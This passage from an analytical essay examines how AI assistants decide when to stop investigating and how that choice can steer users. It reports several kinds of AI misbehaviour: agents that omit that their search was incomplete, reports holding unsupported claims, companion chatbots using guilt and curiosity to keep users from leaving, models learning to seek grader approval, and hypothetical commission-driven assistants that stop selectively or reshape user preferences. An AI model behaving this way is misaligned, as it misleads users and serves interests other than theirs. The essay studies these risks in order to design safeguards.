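Outside control can also correct early stopping. A prompt can't do much once an agent has stopped, because the agent has no further turn to follow it. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) therefore built a separate program that watches a research agent, asks another model whether the work meets the agreed requirements, and restarts the agent if it doesn't. The agent's task was to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires, and with prompts alone,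 even demanding ones, it tended to write its report after one shallow pass.

In one run, the program rejected a report that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. In another, it kept the agent from stopping at a result barely distinguishable from the starting point. The first run still ended with the original model as its answer, so the extra work confirmed a conclusion without improving it. These runs are too few to establish how often reopening work helps. The program also needs the user's budget. Otherwise it may reopen work the user wanted to end.

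Software can enforce limits on time and money without relying on the model, so it is the obvious remedy for an agent that loses track of time. A confidence target still depends on the model's estimate of its own confidence. Most preferences will need both software that enforces the outer limits and an agent that is good at deciding when to stop within them.

### Interim results

A hard limit may leave the user with no answer. An agent can avoid this by keeping a current best answer from the start and showing it to her before it finishes investigating. She can then let the work continue, redirect it, or stop it and use the answer she has.

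The laptop assistant could recommend A after its first look, so that a user in a hurry can buy at once, and start a check without waiting for a reply. It should also say how confident it is and what it is about to check. A user who cares mainly about battery life can then tell it to look only for battery tests, which may keep it from spending ten minutes on the wrong question.

An assistant can also show an interim result instead of asking about the user's preferences. Knowing whether the laptop user loses $1 or $3 a minute was worth $5 on average. When she sees the interim result, she can act on that knowledge herself without putting a dollar value on her time. Reading it for half a minute costs her $1 on average, so her net gain is about $4.

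After the first message, most updates are worth less. The assistant should usually write again only if its recommendation changes, if it is about to reach a limit, or if the work will take much longer than it predicted. Progress reports that don't affect any decision still take time to read. Interim results can't replace a budget when the user has gone to bed, because she won't be there to stop the work.

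The main danger is that the user treats an early guess as a finished answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right on 114 of 284 questions, or about 40%. Such answers are much better than none if the user knows how uncertain they are, but could otherwise be worse than none.

### Admitting that a search was incomplete

The same honesty matters when an agent stops for good, and some agents manage it much better than others. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three recent agents on tasks that required finding every relevant document in a large collection, such as all medical papers that report a particular side effect. The agents were GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, both in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Each agent did ten tasks ten times, each time on a different random half of the collection.

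All three could recognise relevant documents in samples of 100, scoring 93% to 94% on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. On the large collections, though, GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the relevant documents, GPT-6-Astra 69.6% and Opus 5.5 81.9%. The Codex agents mostly read a small sample, wrote rules to pick out similar documents, and ran them on the rest. In one run on a complete collection of 290,956 documents, the model never saw almost 99% of them and missed more than 80% of the relevant ones.

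Rules like these can be a sensible way to save money, provided the user knows that the agent used them. In 184 of 200 Codex runs, the final message did not mention that the search was incomplete. With Opus 5.5, 72 of 100 runs included a warning that the results might be incomplete, and another 27 mentioned only some limitation. The omissions may be partly because the prompt asked for a file of answers. But someone who asks for every relevant document has made it clear that completeness matters. A paralegal who isn't told that a third of the cases are missing has no reason to keep looking.

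Opus 5.5 did better mainly by dividing the documents among sub-agents that read them, which was expensive. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simple program that gave every document to a much cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna. The program found 80.8% of the relevant documents for $29, while Opus 5.5 cost $317. But only 43.5% of the documents the program returned were relevant, compared with 60.9% for Opus 5.5. When a user requires full coverage, having a program give a model every document may therefore be more reliable than asking an agent to be thorough.

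### What a stopping report should contain

To decide whether to accept an answer or ask for more work, a user needs to know what the assistant checked, what it left unchecked, and what more time would probably add. She also needs to know why it stopped, because more time may help if the assistant ran out of time but not if it ran out of useful sources.

After one check favours A, the laptop assistant might write: "I recommend A and am about 90% sure. One set of independent tests supports it. I haven't compared repair costs or confirmed that A runs your accounting software. I stopped because no single further check could change my recommendation. Two more would take about 20 minutes and have roughly a one in ten chance of changing it." She can read this in less than half a minute and act on every part of it.

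The list of what the assistant checked should come from the software's records where possible. Fei and colleagues found that in 72.1% of research runs, the code differed from the method described in the report, and in 60.5% the report contained claims that nothing in the run supported. The records can show which documents the model opened, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' agents, but not whether it understood them. Any serious gap in the checking should appear next to the recommendation. In the runs where an agent found a critical flaw but kept its conclusion, the flaw could appear in one section of the report while the headline stayed the same.

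Predicting what more time would add is the hardest part to get right, because the agent has to estimate what it hasn't found. *SeekerGym* (2026) tested this on 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. An agent gathered information on a topic and estimated how much of the relevant material it had found, which the researchers could check against the full text. The raw estimates were imperfect, but a statistical correction called conformal calibration turned them into usable ranges. It measures the errors on topics where the truth is known and makes the range wide enough to cover most of them. An assistant could then report, for example, that it has probably found between 60% and 80% of the relevant material, and the user could decide whether the rest is worth waiting for.

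The guarantee behind such a range holds only on average, and only if the new task resembles the ones used for the correction. In *SeekerGym*, results depended more on the document than on which model searched. A correction based on encyclopedia articles might therefore be badly wrong for laptop reviews.

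## How the choice of when to stop can steer a decision

An assistant that favours a particular decision can steer the user towards it even if it investigates honestly and accurately reports everything it finds. It can do this through *strategic stopping*, which means ending or prolonging an investigation depending on which decision the evidence so far supports. Economists have mostly studied this in committees, drug approval and sales pitches, but their models apply to any investigation in which one party gathers the evidence and another decides.

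### The warranty

Suppose the laptop user is considering an extended warranty, which has a 30% chance of being worth buying. Buying it leaves her $100 better off if it is worth it and $100 worse off if it isn't, so she buys once she is 50% confident that it is. The assistant can look up the terms, failure rates and repair prices, and it shows her every fact it finds. Each one shifts her confidence a little.

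If the assistant always investigates until the answer is certain, she buys in 30 cases out of 100, and every purchase is a good one. Now suppose the assistant's provider earns a commission on each warranty, so the assistant stops as soon as her confidence reaches 50%. When the evidence goes against the warranty, it keeps looking until her confidence recovers or it has ruled the warranty out. She then buys in up to 60 cases out of 100.

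| What the assistant does | Purchases per 100 cases | Bad purchases | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Investigates until certain | 30 | 0 | $30 |
| Stops at 50%, otherwise continues until it rules the warranty out | 60 | 30 | $0 |

The assistant hasn't said anything false, since the evidence did support 50% when it stopped. But it skipped the rest of the investigation, which would have spared the user 30 bad purchases. On average she does no better than if she had never asked, and worse if she had to wait.

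Part of the effect comes from the assistant continuing after bad news. If it also stopped whenever her confidence fell to 10%, she would buy in 50 cases instead of 60.

The choice between the two laptops works the same way. An assistant whose goal was to sell A would stop immediately, because the user would already buy it. One whose goal was to sell B would be in the same position as the warranty seller and could get her to buy B up to 60% of the time.

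### Why the limit is 60%

A person who updates her beliefs correctly can't expect evidence to raise or lower her confidence on average. In the laptop example, one check has a 62% chance of leaving the user 90% confident in A and a 38% chance of leaving her 37% confident. Weighted by those chances, her average confidence after the check is 70%, which is where she started. If she expected the check to raise her confidence on average, she should already have been more confident. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a *martingale*.

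An assistant can't get around this by choosing when to stop, as long as it bases the choice only on evidence the user has also seen. If q is the probability that the investigation ends in a purchase, her final confidence is 50% with probability q and 0% otherwise, and the average must be 30%:

q × 50% + (1 − q) × 0% = 30%, so q = 60%

Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, derive the general formula for an investigation that stops at either an upper or a lower level of confidence:

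chance of reaching the upper level first = (starting confidence − lower level) / (upper level − lower level)

With a lower level of 10%, this gives 20/40, or the 50 purchases mentioned above.

More reliable evidence ends the investigation sooner but doesn't change the odds of which end point it reaches, because the formula doesn't include the quality of the evidence. This is exact only if confidence moves in small steps. A check as reliable as the laptop checks would raise the user's confidence from 30% straight to 63%, past the point at which she buys. The assistant could then sell the warranty at most 47.5% of the time, so it has more influence when evidence arrives in small pieces.

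The limit also holds only if the assistant is honest and the user reasons correctly. An assistant can sell more than 60 warranties if it invents evidence or if the user overreacts to each favourable fact.

### Influence without secrets

Economists had long studied how people profit from private knowledge, and Brocas and Carrillo asked what someone could gain without it. In their model, a leader gathers free evidence one piece at a time, and the decision-maker sees each piece as it arrives. When the leader stops, the decision-maker chooses one of three actions. The leader prefers the same action whatever the truth is, and each knows what the other wants.

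The leader does best by stopping as soon as the decision-maker is confident enough to take the leader's preferred action. Suppose the decision-maker starts out 50% confident that this action is right for her and needs to be two-thirds confident to take it. In cases where the action is wrong for her, the leader can still get her to take it half the time.

The middle action gives the leader another reason to stop. If a basic warranty earned the provider nearly as much as the full one, and the user was about to decide against both, the assistant would stop while she still wanted the basic one. If the basic warranty earned much less, the assistant would continue for a chance to sell the full one.

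This influence depends on the decision-maker having a threshold. If the user could buy cover in proportion to her confidence, such as three months at 30% and five months at 50%, she would buy three months on average under any stopping rule. Most purchases don't allow this, because people either buy or don't.

Brocas and Carrillo published a later version of the work as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). "It's not necessary to have extra information", Brocas says in *Too Much Information?* (2008), a USC news release about it. The release gives the example of a drug company that publishes every trial but runs no follow-up after encouraging early results. The company itself also misses what a follow-up would have shown, which can be expensive. Five years after Merck launched its painkiller Vioxx, a study it had funded for another purpose found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks,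 and the company faced a $4.85 billion settlement. The release doesn't establish why Merck had not run such a study earlier.

### Full transparency doesn't remove the influence

*Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) studies a sender who can add noise to the evidence and also choose when to stop. Delay hurts the sender, at a rate that stays constant or rises. Under fairly general conditions, the sender does best by showing all the evidence and relying entirely on when to stop, because blurring the evidence makes persuasion slower or its timing riskier.

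Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) reach a related result in *Persuading while Learning* for a sender who learns in private. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and customers adopt a product once they are confident enough. If the sender's confidence moves up and down in steps like a random walk, and the sender is impatient enough, the sender's best rule is to reveal everything until customers adopt and nothing afterward.

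A more patient sender may reveal nothing at first. In one of the paper's examples, customers start out 50% confident that the product is good and adopt it at 72%, and the sender receives one signal in each of two periods. If a late adoption is worth less than about 62% of an early one, the sender should win as many customers as possible in the first period, about 53%. If it is worth more than about 95%, the sender should reveal nothing until the second period.

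Requiring an assistant to disclose all its evidence would therefore barely reduce this kind of influence. Disclosure still helps, because it prevents the assistant from exceeding the martingale limit by hiding bad news.

### What a suspicious user can infer

Distrusting an investigation that ends at a convenient moment protects the user only if the assistant knows something she doesn't. If it has shown her everything, it can't predict the next piece of evidence any better than she can, so she learns nothing about the warranty from its decision to stop. Her confidence should stay at 50%, however suspicious the timing looks, because half of the warranties that reach this point are worth buying. She should ask for more evidence rather than discount what she has.

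Suspicion is more useful when the user cannot see the assistant's work. Suppose she sees only the words "I recommend the warranty". If she believes the assistant always investigates until it is certain, she will buy with complete confidence and be wrong half the time. If she knows its stopping rule, she will give the recommendation only a 50% chance of being right.

Brocas and Carrillo also consider a leader who gathers evidence privately and then decides how much to show. If the decision-maker knows what the leader wants and can verify the evidence she is shown, she can assume the worst about anything missing. The leader then gains nothing by hiding evidence, but keeps all the influence of choosing when to stop gathering it. These conditions may not hold for an AI assistant, because the user may not know about the commission and the assistant's summary can be hard to verify.

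Silence can also be informative. In *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026), a sender watches a changing situation and may send only true updates. It does best by reporting bad news just often enough to keep the receiver listening and using the rest of its capacity for good news. This works on a receiver who believes the latest message until another arrives. Gundogan and Bastopcu point out that a receiver who reasoned fully would notice that good news usually comes quickly, treat a long silence as a bad sign, and be harder to persuade.

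Laboratory evidence gives little reason to rely on people to make these corrections. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could select their samples to win approval from participants playing evaluators. The researchers behaved much as theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. This evidence is only indirect because the researchers chose what to sample rather than when to stop.

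### When the user can demand more

The user can protect herself better if she has some control over when the investigation ends. If she alone decides, and waiting costs her nothing, she will let it run until the answer is certain and gain the full $30. If waiting is costly, she will stop at thresholds like Wald's, based on her losses rather than the provider's commission.

Even the ability to check for herself helps. Suppose she could settle the question by spending an evening reading the contract, which would cost her $20. At 50% confidence, buying immediately is worth nothing on average, while checking first is worth $50 − $20 = $30. She would check, and the assistant would lose half of its sales, so it does better to continue until she is 80% confident and checking is no longer worthwhile. By the martingale formula, this happens 37.5% of the time. Her average gain is $22.50, without her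 ever opening the contract. Brocas and Carrillo prove the general version of this result. The cheaper her own check, the longer the assistant must continue, but if checking costs more than $50, having the option doesn't protect her.

A rival source can do some of this work for her. *Information gatekeepers* studies two opponents who can each pay to add public evidence before someone else decides. In theory, when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. In a laboratory test, participants behaved much as predicted and made mistakes about 15% of the time, more often by gathering too much than too little. People seem to understand the strategy fairly well when they are the ones persuading.

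Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask what happens when the authority to stop changes hands. An informer, such as a drug company, pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. An evaluator, such as a regulator, gains from approving good drugs and loses from approving bad ones. Both see all the results. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

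| Arrangement | Evidence needed for approval | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer makes a single final request | Least | Most | Fewest |
| Evaluator sets the standard in advance | In between | In between | In between |
| Evaluator can always ask for more | Most | Fewest | Most |

With a single final request, the informer stops as soon as the evaluator is willing to approve, as in the warranty example. If research were free and delay harmless, either of the other arrangements would eliminate both kinds of error. But when research is costly, an informer facing a demanding evaluator may give up on a good drug after some bad results, or never begin the research.

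Something similar could happen with the warranty. Suppose the assistant uses checks as reliable as the laptop checks, each check costs the provider $2 in computing, and the commission is $10. One favourable check raises the user's confidence to 63%. If she promises to buy at that point, the provider has a 38% chance of earning $10, so the check is worth its cost. She gains $10 on average.

Without the promise, she would do better to ask for a second check after a good first result, assuming she doesn't mind waiting. But the provider's chance of a sale would then fall to 22%, which is worth $2.20, while the checks would cost it $2.76 on average. A provider that can foresee this won't pay for even the first check, so the user gains nothing. Henry and Ottaviani prove that setting a standard in advance is never worse for either side than keeping the right to ask for more.

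They also find that letting the informer decide when to stop can be best overall if research is expensive enough, but this counts the informer's profit as a benefit. A regulator might reasonably care about drug companies' profits, but the laptop user has little reason to accept bad warranties so that someone else can earn a commission. In their model, being able to ask for more research never leaves her worse off than leaving the decision to the informer.

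### When the user can leave

The commission-seeking assistant leaves the user with an average gain of $0, so she should refuse to listen if listening is any burden to her. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) models this problem. In the model, evidence takes time to gather, each moment spent on it reduces both sides' payoffs, and neither side can make binding promises. The sender chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and the listener can decide and leave at any time.

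Persuasion can fail completely, however little effort it would take. The listener expects the sender to stop at the threshold, so she decides at once. Since she is about to leave, the sender has no reason to aim beyond the threshold, which confirms her expectation.

To keep her, the assistant has to offer more. If it continued until she was 60% confident, she would buy in 50 cases out of 100, of which 20 would be bad, and gain $10 on average. She would stay if listening cost her less than that. Che and colleagues explain why the assistant needn't break off at 50% anyway. If she expects more evidence, she will wait for the assistant to resume instead of buying when it pauses at 50%, so it gains nothing by pausing.

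When continuing takes little time or effort, the assistant can end up disclosing almost any amount, from just enough to reach the threshold to everything it knows, depending on what each side expects of the other. The user's right to leave therefore doesn't reliably protect her. It protects her least when waiting hardly inconveniences her, such as when she goes to lunch while the assistant works, because a very small benefit is then enough to keep her from leaving.

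A sender may also want to keep the user engaged for longer. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2026), a sender designs the flow of evidence, and the other party decides when to stop and what to do. The sender can care about both the decision and its timing. In some cases, the sender's best design begins with a period of suspense, in which inconclusive "plot twists" keep the other party just willing to stay, though they would do equally well by leaving at any point.

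Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. If publicity makes a late conviction more valuable, the prosecutor should look for conclusive proof of innocence, which would end the trial early. If none turns up, the trial ends late and in a conviction. If the benefit of a long trial is instead a plea bargain, the prosecutor should look for conclusive proof of guilt and accept the plea if the search drags on. Even if both searches produced only true evidence and the jury could stop listening at any time, the prosecutor's interests would shape what the jury heard and when. Similarly, the right to stop doesn't fully protect a user if the assistant still decides what to look for next.

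### Skewed samples without intent

A stopping rule can distort what people see even when nobody wants a particular answer. Suppose an assistant judges whether products are popular by reading two reviews of each, and a third only if the first two disagree. For products with 70% positive reviews, the first two will agree 58% of the time. If the assistant calculates the positive share for each product and averages them, it gets about 73%. For products with 30% positive reviews, it gets about 27%.

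The average is distorted because it gives every sample equal weight, even though unanimous samples are small and mixed ones are larger. If the assistant pools all the reviews instead, it gets the correct 70%.

Coenen and Gureckis, in *The distorting effect of deciding to stop sampling*, tested whether people create this kind of skew. They had 276 people draw up to 24 cards from each of 50 decks of red and blue cards. Each card drawn reduced a possible $2 bonus by five cents. One group had to say which colour was more common, and the other had to estimate the share of each colour to within ten percentage points.

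The first group tended to stop early when the cards were all one colour and continue when they were mixed, so its samples were all one colour much more often than those of the group that had to estimate the share. Participants had no reason to prefer either colour, and stopping early on clear evidence was a sensible way to save money.

It is less certain whether such samples mislead people later. In a second experiment, 58 people sampled test answers from the students of two teachers, whose classes averaged 70% and 30% correct. Among those making a two-way judgment about each student, the average of the samples exaggerated the difference between the teachers. But the exaggeration had no statistically reliable effect on how people rated the teachers afterwards (p = 0.11), perhaps because the experiment was too small.

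A later preprint, *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information* (Coenen and Gureckis, 2021), reports that people draw biased conclusions in this way, particularly if they ignore sample size. It never appeared in a journal, so the evidence that people collect skewed samples is stronger than the evidence that the samples mislead them. An assistant can reduce the risk by saying how many reviews it read and pooling them correctly.

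### A biased rule and an intent to deceive

In the warranty example, a user who encounters the 50% rule loses $30 on average whether or not the assistant intends to deceive her. An assistant trained to increase sales might learn to stop when a user is ready to buy, because conversations that ended there earned a reward. A developer might also write "finish once the user has an acceptable option" to save computing costs, without noticing that this instruction ends some investigations just before they would turn up bad news.

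A stopping rule can treat two conclusions differently without being biased against the user. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together would probably want the assistant to stop as soon as it finds solid evidence of danger, but to keep checking if the combination looks safe. Missing a dangerous reaction is much worse for her than avoiding a harmless combination. The rule is biased if the difference serves something other than her interests, such as a commission.

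A single investigation can rarely show whether an assistant's stopping rule is biased. Even a fair assistant will sometimes stop just after the user's confidence passes 50%, because her time ran out or the next check wasn't worth the wait. Evidence of bias has to come from many cases. One could test, for example, whether the assistant would also have stopped if the same findings had favoured the other option. Such a test can reveal a biased rule without knowing the assistant's motives. Showing an intent to deceive would take further evidence that the assistant stopped to keep the user from learning something that might have changed her mind.

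## Pressure on users to stop or continue, and safeguards

An assistant can indirectly affect when an investigation ends by getting the user to stop it early or let it continue. Her choice depends on how much another minute matters to her and how useful another check seems, and a message from the assistant can distort her judgment of either.

Suppose the laptop user loses $1 a minute, and the assistant tells her, falsely, that the price of A goes up in ten minutes. This false urgency makes waiting look expensive, so she buys at 70% confidence. Premature reassurance, such as "You can't go wrong with A", can also lead her to buy at 70% confidence by making another check look worthless. Either way, her expected loss is $60, compared with $37 under the best stopping rule, including her time, so the message costs her $23 on average.

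Curiosity, by contrast, encourages her to continue. "I noticed something odd about B" makes the next check look valuable but gives her no way to judge whether it is. A show of effort can encourage either stopping or continuing, because the labour illusion can make a thin search look complete or a long wait look worthwhile. Guilt makes leaving unpleasant for reasons unrelated to the laptops.

A message can influence a user without pressuring her. If a shop closes in ten minutes, for example, she needs to know. A message becomes pressure when it is false, when it withholds a fact she needs to assess it, or when it penalizes her for leaving in a way unrelated to her decision.

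### Goodbyes in companion apps

Some of the most detailed measurements of pressure on users come from research on AI companions, apps such as Replika and Character.ai that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye.

Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half among the most engaged users. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

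The audit covered six popular apps, with 200 conversations for each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app, then sent a stock farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". Two people sorted the app's replies to the farewell and agreed on nearly all of them. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

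The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbot also implied that leaving would hurt it (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something she would miss (16%) or described physically holding her back (13%). In 3% of the replies, it carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

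The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but a language model sent them after a very short chat. The audit shows what the apps do by default, but it can't show how they treat someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether five of the tactics work. In their experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and received a randomly chosen reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 US adults read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated, on a 100-point scale, whether they would consider quitting it.

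| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

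Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, a boost of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after the curiosity reply. It is so large because people sent almost no messages after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, people stayed about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment explained none of the increase, and neither did guilt, even for the replies that seemed designed to produce it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it relies on what people reported feeling afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the continued conversations. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely, much as they might to a person.

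In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so such tactics may not need a relationship first.

The effect on people's view of the product is the most worrying result. The guilt and restraint replies damaged it badly. On a 100-point scale, readers' intention to warn others about the app rose from 35 after a neutral reply to 62 after "I exist solely for you" and 67 after the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. Readers also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit. The curiosity reply, which held people longest, did no detectable damage on any of these measures, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the guilt reply and keep the curiosity reply. However, the readers hadn't had the conversation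 themselves, and their reactions to a single goodbye can't show how people feel after a hundred.

### From companions to general assistants

De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the rates they found don't apply to those assistants. There is some sign that the curiosity tactic has spread to them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI doesn't report how common such phrases had been or whether they kept anyone in the chat, and the note concerns ordinary responses rather than replies to a goodbye.

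These effects were measured with a companion, so we can only infer whether they would carry over to an assistant that does research. The curiosity reply needs only a short acquaintance and information the user doesn't yet have, and an assistant reading laptop reviews has plenty of that. Guilt would probably carry over less well, since few people feel responsible for whether a search tool is lonely. An agent that persuades a user to pay for another hour of research also takes much more from her than the companion did by keeping users for 80 extra seconds.

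### Where the incentive comes from

In a post about people who turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic writes that training and developers' business incentives might both lead an AI to exploit emotions "to increase engagement or revenue".

Longer use helps companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five apps, sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. This fits the idea that revenue drives the manipulation, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways. Advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of manipulation among those five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from a developer's instructions, optimisation or a side effect of training.

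Pricing can give a provider an incentive to prolong or shorten an agent's work. A provider that charges by the token usually earns more when the agent keeps working. Under a flat subscription, each further check costs the provider money, so the provider gains when the user feels satisfied early. These incentives are inferred from the pricing and are not evidence that any provider has built an assistant to act on them.

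A commission on one option, as in the warranty example, gives the business behind the assistant a reason to end deliberation when that option is ahead and prolong it when it is behind. Written rules may allow this. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but a shop that builds its assistant on such a model can add its own instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a store tells the assistant not to mention competitors and to steer customers back to the store's products, and OpenAI treats following those instructions as correct. If a customer asked that assistant whether it had looked widely enough, the answer could be biased toward the store's products.

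Training can unintentionally produce similar pressure. Developers reward a model when a person or another model approves of its output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models learn to pursue that approval for its own sake.

Pleasing the grader and serving the user usually lead to the same behavior. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts writing that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. To tell these motives apart, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions favored the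 grader's preferences more.

This result shows that the tendency grew in one model during training. It doesn't show an assistant hurrying users or keeping them in the conversation. Which of these a grader would encourage depends on what the grader rewards. A grader who looks for a contented user at the end of the chat favours reassurance. DSArena's voters, who tended to prefer the longer of two finished analyses, would favour more work.

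### Changing the wish instead of meeting it

So far the user's wish has been a fixed target that the assistant either hits or misses. But if the assistant can change the wish, it can satisfy it cheaply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, puts this problem into mathematics. The standard model of an agent's task, called a Markov decision process, scores every step with the same reward function. Carroll and colleagues use a family of functions instead:

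R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is what the assistant does, s′ is the situation that results, and θ is what the person wants at that point. The assistant's actions can change θ, and a step that scores well under one θ can score badly under another.

For the laptop user, θ might be how sure she wants to be. Suppose she starts out wanting about 90% confidence, and the assistant's reward is her satisfaction minus a penalty for computation. The assistant could do the checks, or it could persuade her in one sentence that 70% is enough for a laptop and satisfy the new wish immediately. Either would satisfy her, but persuading her takes less computation and leaves her $23 worse off. An assistant that earned money by the minute might instead persuade her to want 99%, which would take more of her time than the extra confidence is worth.

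Judging the assistant by a user's original wish fails when she formed that wish in ignorance, as she may have if she asked for a quick answer about whether two medicines are safe together. Judging it by her final wish rewards the assistant for persuading her to change her mind. A ban on all influence would forbid even telling her that the next check takes ten minutes, since that may change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to use. They also show that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence.

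The change could also be too slow for anyone to notice. Suppose the assistant stops two percentage points short of the user's usual standard each time she buys something, then stores what she accepted as her new standard. If she started out wanting 95% confidence, her stored standard would be 75% after ten purchases. Each step is small, and at the end her stored preference matches her behaviour perfectly.

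This ratchet is hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues analyse incentives in a formal model, while De Freitas and colleagues observed single conversations and leave the effects of repeated exposure to later research. But the ratchet requires only an assistant that learns from what users accept. A developer could weaken it by storing what users ask for separately from what they tolerate.

### What the developers have promised

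In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals" beyond those that follow from their instructions. The forbidden goals include "revenue or upsell" and evading shutdown. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may still serve them well.

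The rule also covers how long users stay. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a commitment to optimise responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "non-beneficial", and a company that profits from time on its site is poorly placed to decide that. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update to the Spec mentions no change to this rule.

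The October 2025 text requires sub-agents to respect "stop-work requests" from the user. It also counts needless work as a side effect to minimise, because "even simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money". OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. These may help someone who has lost track of time, but session length is a poor guide to whether an investigation has produced enough information.

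Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude. It doesn't want Claude to optimise for engagement or reliance, and it wants people to return only because Claude is of real value to them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct it or shut it down. This is the constitution's main concern about stopping, and it is broader than whether a user can cancel a response.

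These documents describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. A user who wants protection today needs safeguards that work even when the model doesn't behave as intended.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

The user and the assistant can agree on a stopping rule before either has seen the evidence, such as "stop at 90% confidence in either laptop, or after 40 minutes". The assistant then can't wait to see the evidence before choosing when to stop, and if it suddenly presses for a decision, the user can see that it is departing from the plan. Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval gives this some support, because in the model a standard set in advance never left either side worse off than an open-ended right to ask for more evidence.

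A rule set in advance can still be biased. The warranty seller's rule was to stop at 50% and otherwise keep looking, and it leads to just as many bad warranty sales if the assistant announces it beforehand. The user, or someone with no stake in the outcome, has to choose the thresholds, which should differ between options only where the user's own losses differ. Even then, an overconfident assistant will reach its target too soon.

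A fixed rule also can't anticipate everything, as with the two medicines. Letting only the user revise the rule partly solves this. The assistant can still talk her into a revision, so the record should keep the original rule and whatever the assistant wrote just before she changed it.

### A stop control in the user's hands

The model usually ends its own turn. In OpenAI's message format, for example, the model generates the field that hands control back. A stop control should therefore act through the surrounding software, so that it works regardless of what the model would have written next.

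The companion experiment shows that a button does little against pressure to stay. After the reply to their farewell, participants could press a prominent "End Conversation" button at any time, yet many kept typing that they wanted to leave. It would be better to end the work first and let the assistant write only a stopping report afterwards. The report would list unfinished checks in a fixed place, where they look less like a plea to continue.

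An assistant sometimes has a good reason to delay stopping, for instance when it is halfway through moving someone's files. OpenAI wants agents to back up before irreversible steps and record what they have done so that an abrupt stop does less harm, which also leaves them less reason to continue when a user asks them to stop.

The larger gap is that a stop control protects only against too much work. If the assistant reassures a user too early, she needs an equally easy way to ask for more work, and some reason to suspect that she should.

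### A separate judge of sufficiency

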